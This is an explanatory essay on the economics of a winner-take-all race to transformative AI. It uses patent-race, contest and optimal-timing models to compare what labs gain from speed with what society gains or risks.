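# Winner-take-all races to transformative AI: who captures the value and whether speed adds any for society

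## What the race is, and how the private and social values of speed differ

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The term comes from Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He was choosing causes for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, and wanted to define AI by its effect on the world rather than as a kind of mind. He wrote that a system would probably qualify if it could do, without human help, the research behind another world-changing technology, or if it could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 for about what people cost. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people at most mental work. AGI would very likely be transformative, but a system could also transform the economy by being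 superb at a few things, such as designing experiments, and poor at the rest. Economists have since adopted the term transformative AI. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, name nine "Grand Challenges" for their field, including income distribution and safety risks, and a race to build the technology bears on both.

The race is the effort of a few companies, and of the United States and China as rival powers, to build transformative AI first. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, writes that the companies avoid the word "race" in public but are racing for AGI, for talent and for the best model, though he also saw a lull in August 2026. In the United States, Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three companies that began with AI models (OpenAI,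 Anthropic and xAI) and four technology giants that came to them later (Google, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia). Among frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, Gul thinks the contest for the lead is largely between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. China has dozens of developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and the food-delivery company Meituan. It is also a major source of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Gul adds that China cares more about using AI across its economy than about reaching AGI, in which case the two countries are pursuing somewhat different goals.

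The race's spending is easier to measure than its endpoint. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that five American companies plan to spend up to $828 billion on data centres, chips and other infrastructure in 2026: Amazon $220 billion, Alphabet (Google's parent) up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion, Meta up to $145 billion and SpaceX, which includes xAI, up to $88 billion. *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) puts the 2026 total for the first four at nearly three times the level of two years earlier. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their third-quarter spending at over $210 billion, 84% more than a year before. Commitments for future years are larger still. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have committed more than $3 trillion, according to a Bloomberg tally cited in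 *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026), though some of that is for 30-year leases and some is not for data centres. *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh, 2026) lists commitments to buy computing power of $895 billion at Anthropic and $750 billion at OpenAI. Adding these figures together would count some spending twice, because the labs rent much of their computing from the same tech giants.

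Only part of this spending is a bet on arriving first. As Gan (2026) points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a lab has to divide the same chips among serving customers, training stronger models and running safety research. The labs have no agreement on how much goes to speed, and there is no common rule, meaning a limit on speed that binds every racer at once. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the chip maker Nvidia and five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta) signed in late September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits but carries no penalties and sets no limit on how fast they develop AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as pressing ahead and self-policing.

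### Who gets what

A race is winner-take-all when whoever arrives first gets most of the reward, even if others arrive soon after. A lottery is the pure case. Apple picking is the opposite, because even a slow picker is paid for each box. Most real contests fall somewhere in between, and people disagree about where AI falls.

Even a sole winner would not receive everything the technology is worth. Value capture is the share of the total benefit that its makers and their investors keep. Consumer surplus is the benefit users get beyond what they pay. If someone pays $20 a month for a model that does $100 worth of work in that time, the user's surplus is $80 and the maker captures a fifth of the value, before its own costs.

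The private value of speed is what a racer gains by arriving sooner, including whatever it takes from rivals. The social value of speed is what everyone together gains or loses when the technology comes sooner. The two can differ because of business stealing, the economists' term for a gain to one racer that is an equal loss to another. For example, a customer who would have bought from one lab buys from another at about the same price.

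All of this assumes property rights, the claims backed by courts and police that let an owner use a thing, exclude others from it, take the income from it and sell it. The winner's income depends on existing rights in shares, contracts, patents and trade secrets. Powerful AI might also give people access to things that nobody owns yet. The rule of first possession, under which an unowned thing belongs to whoever takes it first, could apply to those.

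### Two labs and one year

Suppose labs A and B would both reach transformative AI in year 5, each with an even chance of winning. The technology is worth 100 a year to society. The winner keeps 20 of that each year for the first 20 years, roughly the life of a patent, for a total of 400. After that, users keep the whole 100. The numbers are invented, and the totals ignore interest. Now suppose lab A could spend 50 to get there in year 4 and win for certain.

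Before spending, A had a 50% chance of winning 400, worth 200. After spending, A is certain to win the 400, so it gains 200, or 150 after subtracting the 50 it spent. B also had a 50% chance and now has none, so it loses 200. A's gain of 200 and B's loss cancel, so this change in who wins the prize has no net value for society.

Users get the technology a year sooner. In the extra year they enjoy benefits of 100 and pay 20 for them, which leaves them 80 better off. The winner's 20 years also end one year sooner, in year 24 instead of year 25, and that saves users another 20. Their gain is therefore 100, the full worth of one year of the technology. Adding everyone up:

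$$200 - 200 + 100 - 50 = 50$$

Society comes out 50 ahead. A's hurry was a good thing, though A's reason for it had little to do with the 100 that made it good. (The 50 counts as a social cost because the engineers, chips and electricity could have gone to something else. Any part of it that ends up as profit for a chip maker only changes hands, and the true cost is then smaller.)

B will also spend 50, because if it stays slow while A hurries, it gets nothing. If both spend, they arrive in year 4 and B regains its even chance of winning. Each lab then expects 150, which is 200 less the 50 it spent, compared with 200 if neither had hurried. Users still gain 100, but the labs have spent 100 between them, so society is no better or worse off than if neither had hurried. Worse outcomes are possible, because a lab facing a fast rival would pay up to 200 to regain a half chance of 400. If both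 paid that much, they would spend 400 competing for a prize of 400. Economists call it rent dissipation when the effort to win a prize uses up its value.

Together the labs take 400 whether they arrive in year 4 or year 5, so any spending on speed is waste from their joint point of view. They would therefore like to agree to wait, but users would lose 100 if they did. Gan likewise notes that the common rule in that model serves the labs' joint interest but is not the best rule for society, since it leaves out both consumer surplus and the losses of people outside the labs.

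### Adding a danger

Speed may also make a catastrophe more likely. Hazard is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Small hazards add up. In Gan's illustration, a hazard of 1% a month for a year accumulates to 0.12, and the probability of catastrophe over the year is then $1 - e^{-0.12}$, or about 11%. (It falls a little short of 12% because a catastrophe in March leaves nothing to lose in April.)

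Suppose A's haste adds, in total, a 1% chance of losing something worth 10,000 to society, including A's own prize. The expected loss is 100, which turns society's net gain of 50 into a net loss of 50.

A does a different sum. What A stands to lose is its own 400, and 1% of 400 is 4. It still comes out ahead by 200 − 50 − 4 = 146, and it still hurries. The other 96 of the expected loss falls on other people. That is the hazard externality, the part of the danger created by one racer's speed that others bear. Here is the whole account for the case where only A hurries:

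| | Prize | Extra year | Spending | Added danger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | +200 | 0 | −50 | −4 | +146 |
| Lab B | −200 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −200 |
| Users and everyone else | 0 | +100 | 0 | −96 | +4 |
| Society | 0 | +100 | −50 | −100 | −50 |

Moving faster may not increase the danger. In Gan's model, a slower lab has more time for safety research before each step up in capability, but it also spends more months exposed to the models it already has. Delay makes the world safer only if the benefit of the extra research outweighs the risk from the extra exposure. Otherwise, the 1% changes sign and moving faster reduces the danger.

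### Which numbers decide

Write $R$ for the winner's prize (400), $p$ for the rise in A's chance of winning it (one half), $c$ for A's spending (50) and $h$ for the added chance of catastrophe (1%). Let $v$ be the yearly worth of the technology to society (100), $m$ the number of years saved (1) and $L$ what everyone would lose in a catastrophe (10,000). Then, with A sure to win once it has hurried:

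$$\text{private value to A} = pR - c - hR$$

$$\text{social value} = vm - c - hL$$

Both lines include the spending and the added chance of catastrophe, but the only benefit in A's line is the prize, and the only benefit in the social line is the years saved.

The social value of A's spending depends on $m$. If A's 50 bought a lead of one month instead of a year, users would gain only about 8, and society would be about 42 behind before counting any danger. A would still be ahead by 146, because a winner-take-all prize is the same for either lead. If the same money brought the technology forward by two years, users would gain 200 and society would be 50 ahead even after counting the danger.

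Society loses on balance once the added danger, $h$, passes 0.5%, because half a percent of 10,000 equals the 50 that society had gained. A would keep going until $h$ reached 37.5%, where the expected loss of its own prize equals its gain of 150. Between those two figures, A would accept a risk that leaves society worse off.

The private motive can also be too weak. Suppose the winner could keep only 4 a year, or 80 over the 20 years. Half of 80 is 40, less than the 50 that hurrying costs, so A would not hurry. If hurrying posed no danger, the world would miss a net gain of 50. This is the usual argument for subsidising research. A gap between private and social value therefore does not by itself show that labs go too fast. Whether they do depends on the size of the prize, how much time the spending saves, and what the haste puts at risk.

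### Five views of the same sum

Most disagreement about the race is about which of these terms is largest. Some people think it is $pR$, the 200 that B loses to A, so racing mostly moves a prize from one lab to another and the money spent on winning is largely wasted. Others think it is $vm$, because the world loses so much in each year without the technology. Those who think racing destroys value point to $hL$, the danger that everyone bears and no racer fully counts. Others reject the assumption that A and B are interchangeable. If the world would fare much better under one winner than under the other, the change in the odds from a half to a certainty is itself a gain or loss to society, and perhaps the largest one. Those who expect no single winner think $R$ is far too big. They doubt that any lab will gain a decisive economic advantage, a self-reinforcing lead that rivals eventually cannot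 overcome, and without one, competition would soon pass most of the winner's 20 a year to users.

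## The view that racing mostly moves a prize from one lab to another

In the example of labs A and B, A's spending brought the technology forward by a year. People who see the race as mostly a transfer think that real labs speed it up by much less, and that most of the extra spending only keeps rivals from winning. The argument holds even if AI is perfectly safe. It comes from economists who wrote about information and patents from the late 1960s on, when their colleagues mostly worried about the opposite problem, that inventors do too little research because others copy the results.

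### Knowing something first

Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, imagined a community of identical people who own corn. Each has 100 units now and next year will have 200 if the weather is good, which has a 60% chance, or 80 if it is bad. They can trade claims that pay out in only one kind of weather. A claim to one unit of good-weather corn costs 0.3 units of present corn, and a claim to one unit of bad-weather corn, which is scarcer, costs 0.5. One person secretly learns that the weather will be good, so their claim to 80 units of bad-weather corn is worthless. They sell it for 40 units of present corn and use those to buy 133 more units of good-weather corn, which leaves them with 333 next year instead of 200.

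If everyone had heard the forecast, prices would have changed, nobody would have bought the worthless claims, and everyone would have ended up with the corn they started with. So the community should pay nothing for the forecast, even though any one member would pay a lot to be the only one who had it.

People in that example only trade. Hirshleifer then lets each person give up one unit of corn now to grow 2.5 more next year, but they must choose in advance which weather to plant for. At the old prices, everyone plants for bad weather. A public forecast of good weather makes them all switch, and each gains 2.5 units. If only one person has the forecast, that person gains 137.5 units, nearly all from trading, and still plants for bad weather because the bad-weather crop, though useless, sells for more. In a community of more than 55 people, publishing the forecast would create more value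 than the holder gains by keeping it secret, but no member would get more than 2.5 units of it.

Hirshleifer distinguishes forecasts from discoveries. A weather forecast tells people early what they would learn anyway, while a discovery reveals something that would stay hidden until someone found it. Transformative AI would be a discovery in this sense. But if a rival lab would make the same discovery three months later, it looks much more like a forecast, because the first lab only brings it about three months sooner.

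Hirshleifer was more cautious about discoveries than people sometimes remember. An inventor can profit by betting on the price changes that an invention will cause, and those changes have no fixed relation to the invention's usefulness. A minor change in locomotives might send a new railway line along a different route, enriching some landowners and ruining others. He concluded that once production is taken into account, there "may or may not be" too much private spending on information.

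Differences of opinion make overspending more likely, as in his example of a horse race. Suppose running the race costs $100 and learning which horse is fastest is worth $5 to society. An owner who is sure their horse will win expects to make $90 from betting, which is too little to pay for the race. But if several owners are each sure of winning, they can share the cost, and the race goes ahead. Investors who back rival labs are in a similar position. If the prize really is winner-take-all, at most one group of investors is right about which lab will win, but every group pays for the race.

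### Arriving too early

Yoram Barzel (1968), in *Optimal Timing of Innovations*, asked when a competitive industry would innovate if the first to do so kept all the benefit permanently. Haddock, in *First Possession Versus Optimal Timing*, reworks Barzel's numbers for farmland, and they work equally well for an invention. In the invention version, some engineers and equipment earn 200 a year in their present use. Because the market is growing, the same resources applied to a new invention would earn 190 next year, 200 the year after that (year $t$), then 210, 220 and so on. Switching before year $t$ makes no sense. After year $t$, the invention earns a surplus of 10, 20, 30 and so on over the present use, and at 10% interest the whole stream is worth 1,100 in year $t$.

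Nobody who waits until year $t$ will get the surplus. Someone will accept a loss of 10 by switching in year $t-1$ to own the surplus afterwards, someone else will accept losses of 10 and 20 by switching in $t-2$, and the date keeps moving earlier until there is nothing left to gain. With these numbers, it stops at $t-10$, where the losses from the ten early years, with interest, total exactly 1,100. The world gets the invention ten years before the best date, and the net gain from having it is zero.

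A patent that expires reduces the damage. If it runs for 20 years from the date of invention, then by the same arithmetic the racers now arrive about six years early, because an earlier start would use up too many of the protected years. They lose about 320 of the 1,100 on the way, and most of the remaining 780 or so goes to the public after the patent ends. Haddock points out that research costs money and nobody would do it without a reward, so the best patent still lasts for some time.

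The argument's weak point is its assumption that the inventor collects the full social benefit. Abramowicz's *Patent Auctions* recounts that Barzel himself called this assumption "quite strong" and accepted that without it invention might come too early or too late. Abramowicz thinks the benefits inventors fail to capture are usually large, in which case delay normally harms society.

### What a racer leaves out

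Barzel's inventors know exactly when they will finish. In the model of Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, they don't. Each of $n$ identical firms decides once, at the start, how much to spend. A firm that spends $x$ gets a rate of success $s$, its chance per unit of time of finishing if it hasn't yet. More spending raises the rate, eventually with diminishing returns. The first to finish takes a prize worth $V$ on the day it arrives, and the rest get nothing. If the rivals' rates add up to $a$ and the interest rate is $r$, a firm expects

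$$\frac{sV}{s+a+r} - x$$

If two labs race for a prize of 100, with an interest rate of 5% and a success rate of 0.2 a year each, each lab's expected winnings before costs are 100 × 0.2 / 0.45, or about 44.4. If one lab raises its rate to 0.25, its expected winnings rise by 5.6 to 50, and its rival's fall by 4.4 to 40. Their combined winnings rise by about 1.1, because the average wait for the prize falls from 30 months to about 27. The faster lab would therefore pay up to 5.6 for a speed-up worth 1.1 to the two labs together.

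So four fifths of the gain came at the rival's expense. In general that share is $a/(a+r)$, which depends on how close the rivals are to finishing. It is 95% if the other lab would on average finish within a year, and zero if there are no rivals.

Each firm ignores the losses it causes its rivals, so each spends more than would be best for all of them together. Too many firms also enter, because a newcomer's chance of winning is largely taken from firms already in the race. Loury found that when more firms compete, each spends less, but the invention still arrives sooner.

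Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, showed that this decline in spending per firm depends on when the firms pay. In their model, firms pay a running cost until one of them wins. More rivals then make each firm spend more, because the race will probably end soon, so a high running cost won't last long, and a slow firm is likely to miss the prize. AI labs have both kinds of cost. A 30-year lease on a data centre is much like Loury's payment at the start, while salaries and rented chips resemble Lee and Wilde's running costs. On either assumption, each firm spends too much and too many firms enter.

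Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, also found that competition in research can push innovation past the social optimum, and that the market may produce "excessively fast research with insufficient risk-taking". If that applies to AI, labs would crowd into the method already known to work and neglect slower ones that might turn out better.

### How much of the prize goes up in smoke

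The simplest contest leaves out time altogether. Each racer's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort, as if every dollar spent bought one ticket in a raffle. (Economists call this a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock.) A racer that spends $x$ while the others spend $Y$ between them expects

$$\frac{x}{x+Y}V - x$$

One more dollar of effort adds $VY/(x+Y)^2$ to its expected winnings, and it stops when that has fallen to one dollar. If all $n$ racers are equal, $Y = (n-1)x$, and putting this in gives

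$$x = \frac{V(n-1)}{n^2}$$

Together they spend $V(n-1)/n$. This is rent dissipation with an exact figure. For a prize of 100:

| Racers | Each spends | All spend | Each expects to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

The five racers could have had the same odds while spending much less. If each spent 1, each would still win a fifth of the time and would expect to keep 19 instead of 4. But any one of them could then raise its spending to 16, win 80% of the time and expect to keep 64, which is why they all end up spending 16. By this formula, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which Gul sees as the main contenders, would together spend two thirds of the prize's value in an equal contest. That figure is not a literal estimate, since the three are not equal and money does not buy chances so neatly.

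In an all-pay auction, unlike in the raffle, the highest bidder is certain to win, and everyone pays their bid, including the losers. Abramowicz notes that others had already compared patent races to this kind of auction. With two equal bidders and a prize of 100, no fixed bid is safe, because the other side can top it by a dollar. In the stable outcome, both bid at random, with every amount from 0 to 100 equally likely. A bid of 60 then wins 60% of the time, so it wins 60 on average and makes no profit, and no other bid does better. Together the two spend 100 on average, but sometimes they spend much more. For example, if they bid 70 and 80, they spend 150.

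Waste grows as the outcome depends more on effort and less on luck. It shrinks when the racers are unequal. If the prize is worth 100 to one bidder but only 50 to the other, average total spending drops from 100 to 37.5, because the weaker bidder often stays out and the stronger one can bid less.

### A race measured in microseconds

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) studies a real contest that very closely resembles these models. It compares two securities that follow the same American share index, a futures contract traded in Chicago and a fund traded in New York. When the price of one moves, the price of the other is briefly out of date, and the fastest trader can make money by trading at the old price. In exchange records with millisecond timestamps, the median length of these opportunities fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011, while the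 typical profit on each unit traded hardly changed. Competition made traders much faster but left the prize about as large as before, at an estimated $75 million or so a year for this one pair.

Spread Networks spent about $300 million laying a straighter cable between Chicago and the New York area. The cable cut the round-trip time from 16 milliseconds to 13, but microwave links were soon faster.

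Price records show only completed trades, so they leave out the traders who lost the race. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, instead used the messages that traders sent to the London Stock Exchange over nine weeks in 2015, including failed attempts to trade or to cancel an order. For the shares of the largest companies, they found about one race a minute per share, most commonly lasting 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races made up about a fifth of trading volume, and six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses. Each race was worth only about half of the smallest step by which a price can move, but scaled up to stock markets worldwide, the total prize came to around $5 billion a year. The message data don't show how much of that prize the firms spent on cables, antennas and engineers, though the contest models would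 predict that they spent most of it.

### When effort also makes something

High-frequency trading fits the theory because the prize hardly depends on the racing. The price gap opens however many firms chase it, and closing it a few microseconds sooner helps almost nobody. Frontier labs differ because they spend much of their money improving models that people use.

Suppose five labs in the raffle compete for $100, and every dollar they spend also creates 50 cents of benefit for people outside the race, through published research or open-weight models, for example. The labs get none of that benefit, so they still spend $80 in total. Outsiders gain $40, which reduces the waste from $80 to $40. If each dollar spent created a dollar of outside benefit, there would be no waste, and with any more than that the race would be a net gain for society.

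If the same 50 cents goes to the winner instead, as a better product it can charge for, effort becomes cheaper for the labs in effect, and they double it to 160. The prize grows by 80, to 180, so they have still spent 80 more than they created. Showing that the labs' effort produces something useful is therefore not enough. If the effort produces less than it costs and the winner keeps the proceeds, making it more productive leads the labs to spend more without reducing the net loss.

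The early patent-race models left both possibilities out. According to the survey by Reinganum (1989), *The Timing of Innovation*, they all assume that the first to invent gets everything and nothing spills over to anyone else. Thompson and Kuhn (2017), in *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?*, found that patent races are common, particularly in information technology. To isolate the effect of winning, they used a regression discontinuity, which compares cases just on either side of a cutoff. The winners went on to do more follow-on research, so the prize affects who does the next round of work as well as who gets the money. This doesn't show that there was more research overall, since a winner may only be doing what the loser would have done.

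Duffy (2004), in *Rethinking the Prospect Theory of Patents*, replies more directly, arguing that patent races limit monopoly profits and leave more for consumers. An earlier invention is patented earlier, so its patent expires earlier. Lab A's hurry saved users 20 in this way. The argument holds for patents, but a lab that keeps its methods as trade secrets has no expiry date to bring forward, and its profits last until rivals catch up.

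Users' gains could still outweigh all the waste. When one of the two labs in the patent race sped up, it gained 5.6, while the earlier arrival was worth 1.1 to the pair. If the technology were worth five times as much to society as the prize is to the winner, the earlier arrival would be worth 5.6 to society, and the lab would have the right incentive. Above five times, even racing labs would hurry too little. The threshold is $(a+r)/r$, which rises quickly as the rival gets closer, reaching 21 for a rival who needs a year on average. In the example of A and B, the technology was worth 100 a year for good and the winner kept 20 a year for 20 years, so at 5% interest the technology is worth about eight times the prize. At that ratio, the labs have the right incentive if the rival would take a little under three years on average. They spend too much on speed if the rival is closer than that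 and too little if it is further away.

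## The view that faster arrival is worth a great deal to society

In the example of labs A and B, the technology was worth about eight times the winner's prize. People who think AI should come faster believe the real multiple is much larger. Inventors have usually kept only a small share of the value of their inventions, so the profit motive alone may bring inventions too late. They also argue that much of the harm from delaying AI would be deaths it could have prevented.

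### What innovators have kept

The best-known estimate of how much value innovators capture comes from the economist William Nordhaus's *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004). Schumpeterian profits are what a firm earns from an innovation beyond the normal return on its capital. If an innovation makes a product $10 cheaper to produce and the price falls by $9.30, the innovator keeps 70 cents of the saving and buyers get the rest. Nordhaus inferred the typical split from productivity and profits in American business outside farming between 1948 and 2001. NBER's summary of the work, *Who Gains from Innovation?*, reports that innovators keep about 7% of the gain at first and about 2.2% over the whole life of an innovation.

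The innovator's share falls because rivals copy the innovation. Nordhaus judged that the innovator's profit shrinks by about 20% a year, while the saving lasts. If an innovation permanently saves $100 a year and future money is discounted at 9% a year, the saving is worth about $1,110 today. The innovator's profit, which starts at $7 a year and shrinks by a fifth annually, is worth about $24, or 2.2% of the total. At a discount rate of 5%, the share would be 1.4%, because more of the value would come from later years, when the innovator earns almost nothing.

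Nordhaus asked whether the share prices of the late 1990s were justified. In his example, as recounted by NBER, the "new economy" is 5% of output, and its productivity growth rises from 5% to 15% a year at no cost. This initially adds about $75 billion a year to social surplus. If the new firms could keep 90% of the surplus, their market value would rise by $6 trillion, close to the actual rise between 1995 and 2000. If they kept only 2.2%, scaling that figure down gives a rise of about $150 billion.

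The 2.2% is an average across the whole economy over half a century. It includes productivity gains that began in universities and government laboratories, which were not seeking profit, so a company with a good patent may keep much more. It also reflects markets where imitators caught up. A lab whose rivals never caught up would not lose a fifth of its profit every year, and its share would stay at 7% or higher.

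Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013) later estimated the social return to research more directly in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*. Using data on American firms from 1981 to 2001, they separated firms that patent in the same fields from firms that sell in the same markets. A firm tends to benefit from research by others in its technical fields, because ideas spread, but research by its market rivals tends to hurt it by drawing away customers, an effect known as business stealing. They found that the benefit was larger than the harm, and estimated the social return to research at about 55% a year, compared with a private return of about 21%.

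Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers (2020), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, used totals for the whole economy, in which one firm's gain at another's expense cancels out. The United States spends about 2.7% of a year's income on research, and income per person grows by about 1.8% a year. If research causes all the growth, each year's spending buys a permanent 1.8% rise in income, which at 5% interest is worth 36% of a year's income, or about 13 times its cost. Allowing for slow adoption and the machinery needed to use new ideas lowers the return, but they found it hard to get it below about four times the cost.

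All this is good evidence that society gains from more research. It is weaker evidence of the return on doing the same research a few months earlier, which is what a lab gets by outspending a close rival.

### What a delay costs in lives

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, measures the harm of delay in years of life lost. About 170,000 people die every day, and the paper assumes that a safe superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, would soon cure most diseases and reverse ageing. Bostrom, a philosopher who did much to start the serious study of danger from AI, surprised many of his readers with the paper. He prefers to compare developing AI to a risky operation on a patient who would otherwise die of heart disease, whereas opponents often compare it to Russian roulette.

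The simplest version of the argument allows only two choices, launching superintelligence now or never. The average person alive has about 40 years left, which is world life expectancy of 73 less a median age of a little over 30. If everyone instead faced the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, about 0.07% a year, they would live another 1,400 years on average. Let $x$ be the chance that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

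$$(1-x)\cdot 1400 > 40$$

which holds for any $x$ below about 97%. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the limit would be 98.6%. It is much lower if the medicine disappoints. With a gain of 20 years instead of 1,360, it is 33%.

A patient can also wait for a better surgeon. In Bostrom's next model, people have a yearly chance of dying $m_0$ of 1 in 40 before the launch and $m_1$ of 1 in 1,400 after a successful one. Safety research meanwhile reduces the risk of catastrophe at a steady rate $\lambda$. Another year of waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die during the year who would have lived through it. The two effects balance when the risk has fallen to

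$$x^* = \frac{m_0 - m_1}{m_0 + \lambda}$$

If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, $\lambda$ is about 0.105 and $x^*$ is about 19%. A world that starts with a 20% risk should wait eight months, and one that starts at 50% should wait a little over nine years. At launch, either would still face a nearly one-in-five chance that everyone is killed. Very slow research favours launching sooner, because waiting reduces the risk so little. If research cuts the risk by 1% a year, $x^*$ is 69%, so a world facing a 50% risk should launch at once.

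Much of this depends on valuing a year of life in the year 3000 as highly as one next year. Discounted at 3% a year, 1,400 years of expected life count as about 33, and the 40 years people can expect now count as about 18. The highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching then drops from 97% to 44%. The table gives Bostrom's best waiting times without discounting and with the 3% rate.

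| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none / none | none / 29 years | 14 / 76 years |
| 10% | 8 months / 2.6 years | 9.4 / 11.3 years | 13.8 / 15.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 / 2.6 years | 3.9 / 3.9 years | 4.6 / 4.6 years |

The model's assumption that everyone has a 1-in-40 chance of dying each year also shortens the waits. It produces the right average lifespan but puts too many of the deaths in the next few years. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year. That is roughly 0.75% of the world's population, less than a third of the model's 2.5%. With the real figure and research that cuts the risk by 10% a year, $x^*$ falls from 19% to about 6%. At a 20% risk, the wait would then be several years instead of eight months, even if only people now alive counted.

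### Fast to capability, slow to deployment

Safety research probably won't advance at a constant rate. Until someone builds a superintelligence, researchers can only study weaker systems and guess at the rest. Once it exists, they can test it under restrictions and use it to help with the research. Bostrom therefore splits the wait into the time until the capability exists and a deliberate pause before full deployment. In his main scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years of the pause, 25% for the next year, then 5% or 10% for five years, and 2% after that.

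The best pause is often 1.3 years, the length of the two fast stages. If the capability is five years away by default and the risk is now 20% or 50%, falling by 5% a year, the best plan is to skip those five years and then pause for 1.3. Deployment would still come 3.7 years earlier than in a world that took five years and never paused. Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". At a starting risk of 80%, hurrying is no longer the best plan in the model.

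These models assume a single decision-maker who chooses the date. Bostrom acknowledges that nobody controls the date, and says that the models alone do not support any particular policy. A badly run pause could push the work into secret or military programmes, or let chips and algorithms accumulate until they produce a sudden leap. He finds a pause most attractive when the leading developer uses its own lead to take precautions, because this needs no regulator and ends automatically when a rival catches up. But he thinks the current lead, whoever holds it, is only a few months, which is well short of 1.3 years.

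### How much danger extra wealth is worth

Longer life is only one of the possible gains. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, began with income alone. A planner can run a powerful AI for as long as it likes. Each year of running raises everyone's consumption by a rate $g$, say 10%, and carries a chance $\delta$ of ending humanity, say 1%. The planner should keep going until

$$v(c) = \frac{g}{\delta}$$

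where $v(c)$ is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so $v$ is now about 6. With the numbers above, $g/\delta$ is 10, and the AI runs until people have become rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their consumption. If the danger were 2% a year instead, $g/\delta$ would be 5, already below 6, and the planner should never switch the AI on.

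How long it takes to get from 6 to 10 depends on $\gamma$, a number that measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When $\gamma$ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. The value of life then rises so slowly that the AI runs for 40 years, by which time consumption has grown 55-fold and the accumulated chance of extinction is one in three. When $\gamma$ is 2, wellbeing has a ceiling. On a scale where the average American today has 6, doubling consumption raises wellbeing to 6.5, and infinite consumption would raise it only to 7. The planner then stops the AI after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the accumulated chance of extinction is 4%.

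The same reasoning explains why people who agree on the facts might still disagree about AI. With $\gamma$ at 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at 2.5 times their own yearly consumption, while the average American values it at 6 times. When the danger is 2% a year, $g/\delta$ is 5, which is between those two values, so the poorer person should accept a gamble that the average American should turn down.

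Jones then allowed for the AI to lengthen lives as well. In this second model, the risk of extinction comes all at once, and the table gives the highest risk that the planner should accept. "Longer lives" means that the yearly death rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

| $\gamma$ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, longer lives | Infinite consumption, longer lives |
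|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

With $\gamma$ at 2, infinite wealth is hardly worth more than fast growth, because it can only raise wellbeing from 6 to 7, and ordinary growth would deliver much of that anyway. Longer life has no such ceiling, and Jones notes that longer lives and extinction risk are "in the same units". Halving the death rate makes the future worth a third more at his discount rate, which alone justifies an extinction risk of about 25%.

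So the case for accepting great danger depends mostly on medicine. On these numbers, people who expect AI to make the world rich but not much longer-lived should accept a risk of at most a few per cent. Jones left out the option of waiting while safety improves. Houlden (2024) extended the model to include it in *The AI Dilemma* and, after correcting a coding error in August 2025, found that some pause is best in certain cases.

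### Growth as a way out of danger

Bostrom and Jones both treat speed as bringing benefits but adding risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that faster growth can reduce the total risk. The world already has dangerous technologies, such as nuclear weapons, and would stay exposed to them indefinitely if progress stopped. Suppose the present level of technology carries a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each year, and the world needs 100 years to reach a safe level. The chance of catastrophe before then is about 9.5%. If progress were twice as fast, the world would need only 50 years, and the chance would be about 4.9%.

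Wealth also helps because, as in Jones's model, richer people value life more relative to consumption and so will pay more for safety. Danger may therefore rise at first and later fall as the world grows richer, a pattern that Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an "existential risk Kuznets curve". Faster growth brings the safer period sooner, though it may still be worse in the short run. Goff (2025) notes in a summary that acceleration can lower civilisation's life expectancy even while it improves the odds of surviving for good.

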